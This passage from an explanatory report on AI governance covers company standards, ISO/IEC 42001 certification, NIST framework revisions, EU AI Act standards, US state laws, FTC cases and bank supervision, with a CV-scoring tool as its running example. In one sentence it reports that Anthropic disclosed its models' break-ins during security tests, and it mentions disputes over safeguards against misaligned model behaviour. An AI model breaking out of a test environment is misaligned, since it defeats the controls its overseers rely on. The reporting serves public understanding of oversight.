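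Each level has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has abilities or uses that call for more assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, and chatbots that form emotional ties with users. For example, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) mentions especially rigorous measures for systems with the greatest hacking ability. If Microsoft made the CV tool, it would presumably apply the core requirements for applications and review the tool as a sensitive use, because it affects people's access to jobs. If the tool also emailed applicants and booked interviews, the requirements for agents would apply too.

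The other main change is the split into a Developer Chapter and a Deployer Chapter. The Deployer Chapter would apply if Microsoft bought the CV tool from another company for its own recruiters. Microsoft's staff would first study the maker's documentation, then assess the risks of their own use and record why they went ahead. They might also consider how the tool would change recruiters' jobs. Microsoft doesn't allow deployments in its restricted categories. The Developer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses its own products or builds a custom system for a customer.

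This structure suits the CV example better than version 2's, because it separates the model from the tool and includes the buyer. Microsoft says more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped write the new version, and that the company analysed over 100 enacted and proposed laws. It also consulted outside experts.

Outsiders can't check the result in detail, because Microsoft appears to have published only a summary of the changes, not the new text. The latest full public version is from June 2022. Microsoft released it partly to "invite feedback from others", and it specified exactly which systems needed a comparison of selection rates. The summary doesn't show whether that rule survived. Microsoft could publish dated editions of the new requirements, as it does with other documents, even if its planned regular updates would soon make each one out of date.

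### What Google removed from its AI Principles

Google's change concerned what the company would refuse to build. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published seven objectives for AI, along with four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
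- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed this list of things it wouldn't build and replaced its seven objectives with three broad ones: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The new text still mentions international law and human rights, but as principles that human oversight and due diligence should respect.

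Google gave two main reasons. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. In Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), Laurie Richardson, another vice president, points out that AI has become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that bodies such as the G7 and ISO have written their own frameworks.

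Critics saw the change as Google dropping a promise when it became inconvenient. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, said it meant Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch argued that the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

Richardson's point partly holds for models. A model that reads satellite images may have no main purpose, since it can help find flood victims or choose targets. But the 2018 list covered applications, and a targeting system has a fairly clear purpose even if the model inside it doesn't. The ISO frameworks don't fill the gap either, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide what it will build.

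Google says it pursues AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It had nearly the same test in 2018, but it also had a list, since dropped, of applications it ruled out however it weighed their benefits. An outsider could compare a weapons contract with that list and tell whether Google had broken its commitment. With only the balancing test, Google does the weighing, and an outsider can only disagree with its judgment.

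Google still has rules for particular products and uses, but they are narrower than the deleted list, which limited which businesses Google would enter. Google forbids customers from using its models in certain ways, and it may require parental controls in an application for children.

### The order to revise the AI RMF

Google changed its own principles, whereas the White House ordered NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI RMF. NIST put a notice of the order above its online copy of version 1.0 but did not change the text, which still describes responsible AI as "equitable" and lists sustainability among its core concepts. Any deletions would take effect in the draft successor.

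Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has a category on workforce diversity and a subcategory on the environmental impact of AI. NIST gives misinformation more weight in the Generative AI Profile, where it lists "information integrity" as one of twelve risks.

The White House argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression, and that federal agencies should buy AI that is objective rather than AI that promotes a social agenda. The free-speech argument is strongest for misinformation, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation and officials have sometimes been wrong about it. If a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk, a company may block lawful opinions to look responsible, even though the framework is voluntary. Supporters could add that a shorter list of harms is easier for a small firm to use, and that climate policy has little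 to do with whether a CV tool works.

They could also point out that politics had influenced NIST's guidance before. NIST (2025) notes that it developed the Generative AI Profile partly to fulfil an October 2023 executive order. President Biden issued that order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The case against deleting a word from a guideline is that the harm remains. A chatbot that invents a court case gives false information, regardless of anyone's politics. A data centre uses a measurable amount of electricity. If a CV tool selects half as many people from one group as from another, an engineer can measure the disparity, and the employer may have to defend it in court because US law still prohibits discrimination in hiring.

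The process is also open to objection. NIST developed version 1.0 over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, and companies adopted it partly because it represented broad agreement. If each new administration can have harms added or removed to suit its preferences, a company that plans its testing around the framework may have to change course every four years. Public comment on the draft answers part of this objection, but only if NIST is free to act on comments that oppose the order.

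Much depends on how NIST removes the references to DEI. The workforce category concerns who manages AI risk, and a tool maker could test its product properly without it. NIST could also keep the separate subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias without mentioning DEI. But version 1.0 explains fairness partly in terms of "equity", so deleting every passage that contains the word could also weaken the part that matters most to the applicants.

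## Company rules, certificates and contracts

The White House can have NIST rewrite the AI RMF, but neither the current version nor a rewritten one binds a company that hasn't agreed to follow it. Companies do agree to follow guidelines, by making them internal rules, having outside auditors certify that they comply, or signing contracts with buyers that require it. These arrangements differ mainly in who is likely to notice a breach and what they can do about it.

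### Rules inside a company

Microsoft's product teams have to follow the Responsible AI Standard because their employer requires it. A Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the programme. The other members are corporate vice presidents from across the business. Leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, and "champions" in the product groups help with the daily work. The Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which is useful because a colleague may be the only person who knows that a team skipped a test.

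Version 2 of the Standard dealt with exceptions mostly through plans that teams agreed with their reviewers when a system missed its release criteria. For a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants, the team also had to consult the Office of Responsible AI. The plan covered how to manage the gap "until it can be closed", but Microsoft set no deadline and didn't tell teams to publish the plan. Teams also had to set release criteria for the goal of telling people when they are dealing with AI, but Microsoft didn't specify what should happen if a system missed them.

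Some flexibility makes sense, since teams that were never allowed to miss a target would probably set easy ones. But a plan with no end date can turn into a permanent exception. Microsoft's published summary of the 2026 edition doesn't show whether this has changed.

Outsiders can't enforce the Standard. An applicant whom a Microsoft program wrongly rejected has no contract with the company, and the Standard gives them no right to a hearing or to compensation. If Microsoft told customers that it had met a requirement when it hadn't, they might have a claim for false advertising under consumer or contract law, but not under the Standard.

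Google's *Responsible AI practices* page is even less binding. Google offers it as advice to any developer and doesn't check whether anyone follows it. Google's own staff must meet separate launch requirements. For example, an application that generates audiovisual content must include a robust way to show where the content came from, such as Google's SynthID watermark. According to Google, executive reviewers then assess the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch.

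### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

Certification brings in someone from outside the company, though the company pays them. Suppose the small firm that sells a CV-scoring tool wants a certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42001, whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) adopts unchanged, the firm makes most of the important choices itself:

1. It sets the scope. If it includes only the department that builds the tool, the "top management" that must show commitment is whoever runs that department.
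2. It sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for the firm, for individuals and for society.
3. It chooses controls, meaning measures to reduce the risks, and compares them with the 38 in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any that it needs. It can also design its own.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
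5. Designated managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

The firm might exclude a control on preparing training data because it buys its language model and trains nothing, which is a fair reason. It can also exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it. This is riskier because the firm wrote the assessment. If it underestimated the chance of unfair scores, it could leave out the control that would have exposed the mistake. An auditor can challenge either exclusion, and so can a buyer who sees the statement. SAP, the German software company, publishes its statement, but buyers may have to ask other companies for theirs.

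The firm then conducts an internal audit and a management review before an outside auditor examines it in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the firm is ready. The statement of applicability is one of the first documents auditors review, according to *ISO 42001 Controls List*, a guide from CertPro, a company in the certification business. In Stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to check whether the firm follows its documented processes. The firm has to correct any major nonconformity, such as a missing required process, before it can be certified. For a minor one, it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it.

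A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewal. If the firm stops meeting the requirements, the certification body can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or narrow its scope. The firm may then lose customers, but it pays no fine and can keep selling the tool.

Auditors check only a sample, so they can miss things. If a company has 40 AI systems in scope and four never had an impact assessment, an auditor who picks five systems at random has a 57 per cent chance of missing all four. If nobody notices the omission and the auditor draws a fresh sample of five at each of the next two surveillance audits, the chance of missing it at all three audits is 19 per cent. Picking the riskiest systems would be better than picking at random, as long as the company has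 identified them correctly.

### Who checks the auditors

ISO and IEC write standards but leave audits and certificates to private certification bodies, which are in turn checked by accreditation bodies. For example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, the firm that audited Anthropic and issued its certificate. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited body, so a careful customer looks for the accreditor's name as well as the auditor's.

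The rules for certification bodies address a conflict of interest, since an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from selling clients advice on building the systems they will audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements on auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, remote audits and the content of the certificate (ISO, 2025). A mandatory annex covers how long an audit should take, which should make it harder to win clients by offering a quick one.

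These additional rules arrived in July 2025, after Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic had obtained their certificates, so the first auditors worked from the general standard. The British Standards Institution (BSI) catalogue entry for the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), describes AI management systems as "a new certification market", so experienced auditors are presumably still scarce. In January 2026 the UK's accreditation service approved BSI as the first certification body under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

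### Which AI developers hold the certificate

Several large developers do, but their certificates cover different things:

- Amazon Web Services: four services, namely Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS announced the certificate in November 2024 and reported no findings from its first surveillance audit a year later.
- Anthropic: "our AI management system", in the words of Anthropic (2025). The announcement gives no narrower scope, and neither does the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register.
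- Google: the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace.
- IBM: the management system for its Granite language models, as described by Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.
- Microsoft: Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and Security Copilot. The source is Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

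Amazon's original list of services covered by its certificate left out Rekognition, its image-analysis service, which can compare faces. A police force that bought Rekognition because "AWS is certified" would have wrongly assumed that the auditor had examined it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, counts it among the companies that do. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, and the introduction to its *Trust Portal* doesn't mention the standard either. A buyer who needs the certificate may want to ask to see it.

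NIST has no equivalent certificate for the AI RMF. Companies can hire consultants to judge how well they follow it, but this gives them a consultant's assessment rather than certification. Google, for example, reports that an outside evaluation rated its cloud AI "mature" on readiness for both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

### Does a managed process make a safe product?

Critics say a management-system certificate shows only that a company manages its AI, not that the AI is safe or fair. They are right that the auditor examines the company's management. Bologa thinks the certificate is valuable to corporate customers but points out that it doesn't guarantee accurate answers or freedom from bias. For example, the maker of the CV tool could decide that wrongly rejecting one qualified applicant in five is an acceptable risk. It could pass the audit if it measured the error rate, had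 its managers approve the risk and kept the records, even though many applicants would call the tool unfair.

Defenders reply that bad processes cause many bad products, and this is true of a lot of ordinary failures. If somebody deletes code that a model still depends on, or one program sends hours to another that expects days, it is usually because nobody had the job of checking. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should have given someone that job.

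The reply works best for outcomes that the company itself would regard as mistakes, because the company then has its own interest in using the process well. It is much weaker when the product does what the company intended and the harm falls on someone else. An employer may be happy with a tool that saves its recruiters 200 hours, even if the tool rejects good applicants nobody will ever hear about. Keeping records doesn't change the company's decision to accept that risk, though the records might help a court or a journalist find out who made it.

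A certificate doesn't rule out process failures either. Anthropic had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001 for about 18 months when it began, in July 2026, to disclose its models' break-ins during security tests. A management system should make someone responsible for tasks such as checking that a test environment isn't connected to the internet by mistake. This is only one company, and nobody knows how many other mistakes its processes caught. The standard also requires a company to deal with any nonconformities it finds, and auditors can check at the next surveillance audit whether it did.

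### Certifying the system itself

IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme run by the engineers' association, comes closer to what the critics want because it can assess a particular AI system. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An IEEE-authorised assessor decides which criteria matter for the system and how much, then examines the developer's evidence. If the result is good enough, IEEE issues a certification mark for the product. IEEE also certifies people as assessors, so a buyer should check whether a "CertifAIEd" badge belongs to the product or to an employee.

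One of the first marks went to Wiener Stadtwerke, the city of Vienna's utility company, for software that sorts customers' emails. The advantage of this approach is that a resident who writes about a gas bill can learn that somebody examined the program that will sort the email. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the whole company would give the resident less information about that program, but more about how the company would handle the next one.

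The assessment still partly concerns documents and procedures. The bias criteria, for instance, cover how the developer identifies and deals with bias, and a mark doesn't mean that error rates are equal for every group. Another disadvantage of assessing a system rather than an organisation is that the system may change next month. If the CV tool's model maker replaces the underlying model, the old assessment applies to a product that is no longer on sale. A sensible buyer might ask for evidence about the current version and evidence that the company will test the next one.

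### What a buyer can put in a contract

A contract can make any guideline binding, including one that its publisher calls voluntary. But a clause that only requires the supplier to "follow the AI RMF" would be hard to enforce, because NIST sets no thresholds and the two sides could disagree over whether the supplier had complied. An employer buying the CV tool would do better with verifiable terms, such as requiring the supplier to test selection rates every three months at the employer's own cut-off, report the results within ten days, and correct any ratio below 0.8 within 30 days.

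In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to include contract terms that bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. The instruction binds the agencies, and vendors become bound when they sign the contract. Compliance can be checked in principle, but an agency would need access to the vendor's records to prove a breach.

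An executive order of July 2025 requires federal contracts for language models to hold vendors to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second is about as vague as "fairness" and at least as contentious. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or evaluations. If a vendor loses the contract because it broke the terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, it must pay the cost of taking the system out of service.

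European public buyers have a more detailed template in the EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A supplier that accepts the full version agrees to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, support human oversight and cooperate with audits. Buyers can choose whether to use the clauses. The clauses don't cover liability, payment or governing law, so a city that adds them to an otherwise weak contract may have a clear right to audit its supplier but be unsure what remedy it has for any problems it finds.

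Private companies write similar terms. Microsoft's data protection requirements for suppliers include provisions on AI, and it uses ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as evidence of compliance. A supplier in that position can refuse certification only by giving up Microsoft as a customer.

When a supplier breaks a contract, the buyer can usually demand a repair. Depending on the terms and the seriousness of the breach, it may also be able to withhold payment, end the contract or sue for its losses. Suing is less useful when losses are hard to prove. An employer whose tool rejected 50 good applicants, for example, would struggle to show what that had cost, because it can't say how well people it never hired would have worked. With a fixed refund for each missed test, the buyer has to prove only that the supplier missed the test. Ending the contract can also be expensive if the employer has no other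 way to read 400 applications.

The applicants are in a worse position than the employer. They didn't sign the contract, so in most cases they can't enforce it, even if the employer overlooks a failed fairness test because the tool saves money.

### Rules that model makers impose on customers

Contracts also carry rules from the seller to the buyer. Companies that make AI models publish usage policies, and customers accept them as a condition of access. Three of these policies have provisions relevant to the CV tool:

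| Model maker and policy date | Rule on decisions about jobs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions about employment without human review |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights, in areas such as employment, without human supervision |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure that AI is involved, if the use is consumer-facing |

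All three aim for human review, but none defines how thorough it has to be, so a recruiter who clicks "approve" on 400 scores in ten minutes has arguably reviewed them. Anthropic's version may not apply to the CV tool, because the tool's maker sells to employers and Anthropic clarified in 2025 that its requirements for high-risk uses don't extend to dealings between businesses.

The model maker enforces its own policy. It can warn a customer, restrict what the model will do or close the account much faster than a court could act. But it first has to find out about the breach. The misuse monitoring that Google describes covers its consumer products. Business customers often have stronger privacy promises, which limit what the model maker can see. A request to score a CV also looks the same whether or not a person will read the result, so the model maker could examine every request and still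 not know if the employer was breaking the rule.

Microsoft ran into this limit with a customer in Israel. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September switched off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft already had the power to enforce its terms, but it relied on the newspaper's reporting to learn when to do so. It said the reporters' sources had information that it couldn't get itself because of its commitments to customer privacy.

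A large enough customer can try to change the policy instead. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The maker of the CV tool could not apply that kind of pressure. If the model maker closed its account, employers might lose the tool the same day, and their contracts with the tool maker would determine who paid for the disruption.

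## Laws and regulators that give guidelines legal effect

A contract between the maker of a CV-scoring tool and an employer gives applicants no rights, but a law can. Lawmakers rarely copy a whole guideline into a statute. More often, they attach legal consequences to a text that someone else wrote and can revise. A company that follows the text may be presumed to comply with the law or may have a defence in court, and a company that publishes its own rules and then ignores them may have to pay a penalty.

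### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These include software for choosing job applicants or scoring people's credit, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as machinery. For the CV tool, the Act divides the work between the tool maker, which it calls the provider, and the employer, which it calls the deployer:

- **Data:** The tool maker must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and correct them.
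- **Human oversight:** The tool maker must design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it. The employer must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it.
- **Monitoring:** The tool maker must collect evidence of how the tool performs throughout its life, under a written plan, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The employer must watch how the tool works, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

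The voluntary guidelines didn't specify how soon to report an incident or who should tell the applicants. The Act specifies both, but it doesn't define "sufficiently representative". Breaching these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small firms, so a tool maker with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000.

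### How a European standard gets legal effect

The details that the Act leaves out are supposed to come from harmonised standards. In February 2026 the European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to a European standards body, listing the legal requirements that need a standard.
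2. A committee drafts the standard. For AI this is JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers, who explain the law and comment on drafts but can't vote.
3. The Commission assesses the finished text against a checklist. For example, a requirement should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce the tests.
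4. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins.
5. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Only one AI standard, on quality management, is known to have completed the first four steps. It reached public enquiry in October 2025 as prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, and the two bodies published it in July as EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. A week later, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date, listed the other standards as still in development. CEN and CENELEC then had only about ten weeks to meet their target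 of finishing the main set by the end of 2026.

If the tool maker follows EN 18286, an authority that doubts its quality management has to show what is wrong with it. The tool maker is free to use its own arrangements instead, but then it has to explain why they satisfy the Act. Following the standard saves a small firm money, because it would need lawyers to explain its own system to regulators in 27 countries.

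The presumption, however, extends only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission notes in its request for the standards. EN 18286 covers the quality management system, so it won't help the maker of a CV tool whose training data include hardly any applicants over 50. For that, the firm would need the standards on datasets and bias, which were still unfinished in October. The Act also lets the maker of a hiring tool assess its own conformity and sign a declaration, with no outside check required before the tool goes on sale. An authority may therefore first read the file after something has gone wrong.

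### Why ISO/IEC 42001 isn't enough

A company cannot assume that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate satisfies Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. The Commission decided that the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's.

ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and a management system deals with uncertainty that could affect the organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The tool maker could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit while accepting a high rate of wrongly rejected applicants, but its own tolerance for error doesn't determine whether the tool is lawful under the Act.

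The certificate is still useful preparation, because a certified firm can reuse its document control, internal audits and assignment of responsibility for risks. It has to add the parts specific to the Act, such as a strategy for complying with it and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

### The delay and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. After CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, the Commission gave them until August, and they missed that date too.

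Lawmakers then moved the Act's own deadlines. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

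The European Union (2026) said in the recitals that the late standards were one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. This is a fair reason for a delay, since a firm that designed its tests in 2026 might have had to redo them when the standard came out. But slow drafting by private bodies also postponed legal protection for the public. A job applicant whom a hiring tool treats unfairly in January 2027 can use the older laws on discrimination and data protection, but not the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

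Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is right that a new date doesn't make a requirement easier to meet. But the regulation also simplified documentation for smaller companies and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, so "cosmetic" is too strong a word for it as a whole.

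Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, as the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It pointed developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code can help a developer demonstrate compliance, but only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the developer complies.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows a named guideline. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes one that names NIST's Generative AI Profile. It protects a company only if the company discovered the violation itself, through an internal review, while substantially complying with the latest version of the Profile or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as such a framework.

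The Texas law also protects a company that discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming, or through feedback from users and others. A developer that red-teams its product may therefore get the protection without following NIST's guidance.

The violations are also narrow. Among a few other things, Texas forbids companies to build or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or crime, or produce certain sexual material. Unequal results alone don't prove intent. If the CV tool selected half as many people from one group as from another, the tool maker might have broken US hiring law, but not necessarily the Texas AI law. The Texas safe harbour is no defence against claims under US hiring law. A company that set out to discriminate seems unlikely to catch itself in a well-run internal review, so the protection makes more sense for a large company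 in which one team broke the rules and another found out.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it couldn't, plus daily fines if the violation continues. The attorney general can also ask a company under investigation what metrics it uses and how it monitors the system. This could encourage record-keeping more than the safe harbour does, because a company without records would struggle to answer.

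Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, changes by NIST can alter the conditions for a defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. This would happen if NIST deleted references to misinformation from the Profile, as the White House instructed it to do for the main framework.

Colorado's provision was broader, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. A company that found and cured a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise followed NIST's AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature first delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting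 them ask for a human review. It drops both the duty to run a risk-management programme and the defence based on NIST's framework.

A company that adopted the AI RMF in 2024 mainly to prepare for Colorado's AI law has lost that legal benefit. It may still find the work useful, but the episode is a reason not to choose a framework just to satisfy one state's law.

### Published safety frameworks in California and New York

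California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards, but the company doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

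The frontier safety frameworks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began as voluntary documents. Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework and protects employees who report certain dangers. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

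A company can still change its framework, but it must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore have replaced its pledge to pause with a weaker one if it had met those requirements. It could no longer leave the pledge on its website and ignore it. The law makes companies more likely to keep a promise while it is published, but doesn't stop them from withdrawing it. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

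In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied. Under SB 53, the exact wording of a company's own policy can now be a legal question, but only the attorney general can take it to court.

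Amendments have made New York's RAISE Act similar to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies the law covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The state is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, and this oversight could matter more than the fines.

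In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The executive order can't repeal those laws, but a court or Congress could make them unenforceable.

### False claims to follow a guideline

A company that publicly claims to follow a guideline can face legal action if the claim is misleading, even where no law requires it to follow the guideline. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer and matters to the customer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

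The FTC used this power against IntelliVision, which advertised its face-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this claim. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised, and had used software to make variants of those pictures. Under a settlement that became final in January 2025, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or bias without reliable tests to support them. It paid no fine, which is common for a first case of this kind, but a company can be fined for breaking such an order.

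The FTC has also acted against a certifier for false claims about certification. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked each company every year. According to the FTC, it skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000. An auditor that certified AI management systems without doing its surveillance audits could face a similar case.

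How easily anyone can prove deception depends on how specific the claim is. Suppose the tool maker's website has one of these sentences:

| Claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| "We believe in fair AI" | Practically nothing |
| "Our approach is aligned with the NIST AI RMF" | Evidence that the firm had done little or none of the work |
| "We test selection rates every three months" | One quarter without a test |
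| "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | No valid certificate |

EU consumer law makes nearly the same distinction. A trader that advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct may be acting unlawfully if it then breaks a commitment in the code, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The law bans falsely claiming to have signed a code in all circumstances. These rules protect consumers, so an employer buying the CV tool would have to rely on other laws.

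Deception law therefore works best for the practices and requirements in a guideline, and hardly at all for its principles. Perversely, it also lets a company avoid legal risk by claiming less. A tool maker that tells nobody about its testing is safe from a charge of deception whether it tests every quarter or never. Laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53, stop the companies they cover from skipping tests and saying nothing about it.

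### Bank supervision

A bank regulator can give guidance practical weight without making it binding, because its examiners regularly visit and question banks. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. Its 16 components include data governance, human control, testing, monitoring, outside suppliers and internal audit.

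The framework grades systems by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced they are. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated language model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach is sensible, and useful for a bank that has a committee to oversee its chatbot but not its payment script. Higher-risk uses may call for less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent checks.

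The document mainly covers generative AI and agents. For older kinds of predictive model, such as one that estimates which borrowers will default, the OCC refers examiners to separate principles on model risk. A bank that uses such a model to assess loans and an agent to write to applicants would need to look at both texts.

The framework, which the OCC wrote for its examiners, creates no new legal duties for banks. Most provisions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, and banks don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Under a rule it adopted in 2021, the OCC can't take enforcement action against a bank merely for departing from supervisory guidance, but it can act if the bank breaks a law or operates in an unsafe or unsound way.

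In practice, the difference may feel small. If an examiner asks a bank who can switch off its payment agent and nobody knows, the examiner can't cite the bank for violating the framework, but can record a weakness in its controls, ask for a plan to correct it and check later whether the bank has done so. Serious weaknesses can lower a bank's supervisory rating or lead to a formal order. Managers therefore have good reason to prepare answers to the framework's questions, even those they could lawfully ignore.

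This gives supervision an advantage over the other routes, because an examiner can find a problem before it harms anyone and without a complaint. However, examiners' findings are generally confidential, so customers can't learn whether their own bank did well. Supervision also requires a regulator with examiners, and no examiner visits the maker of the CV tool.

### The White House accord

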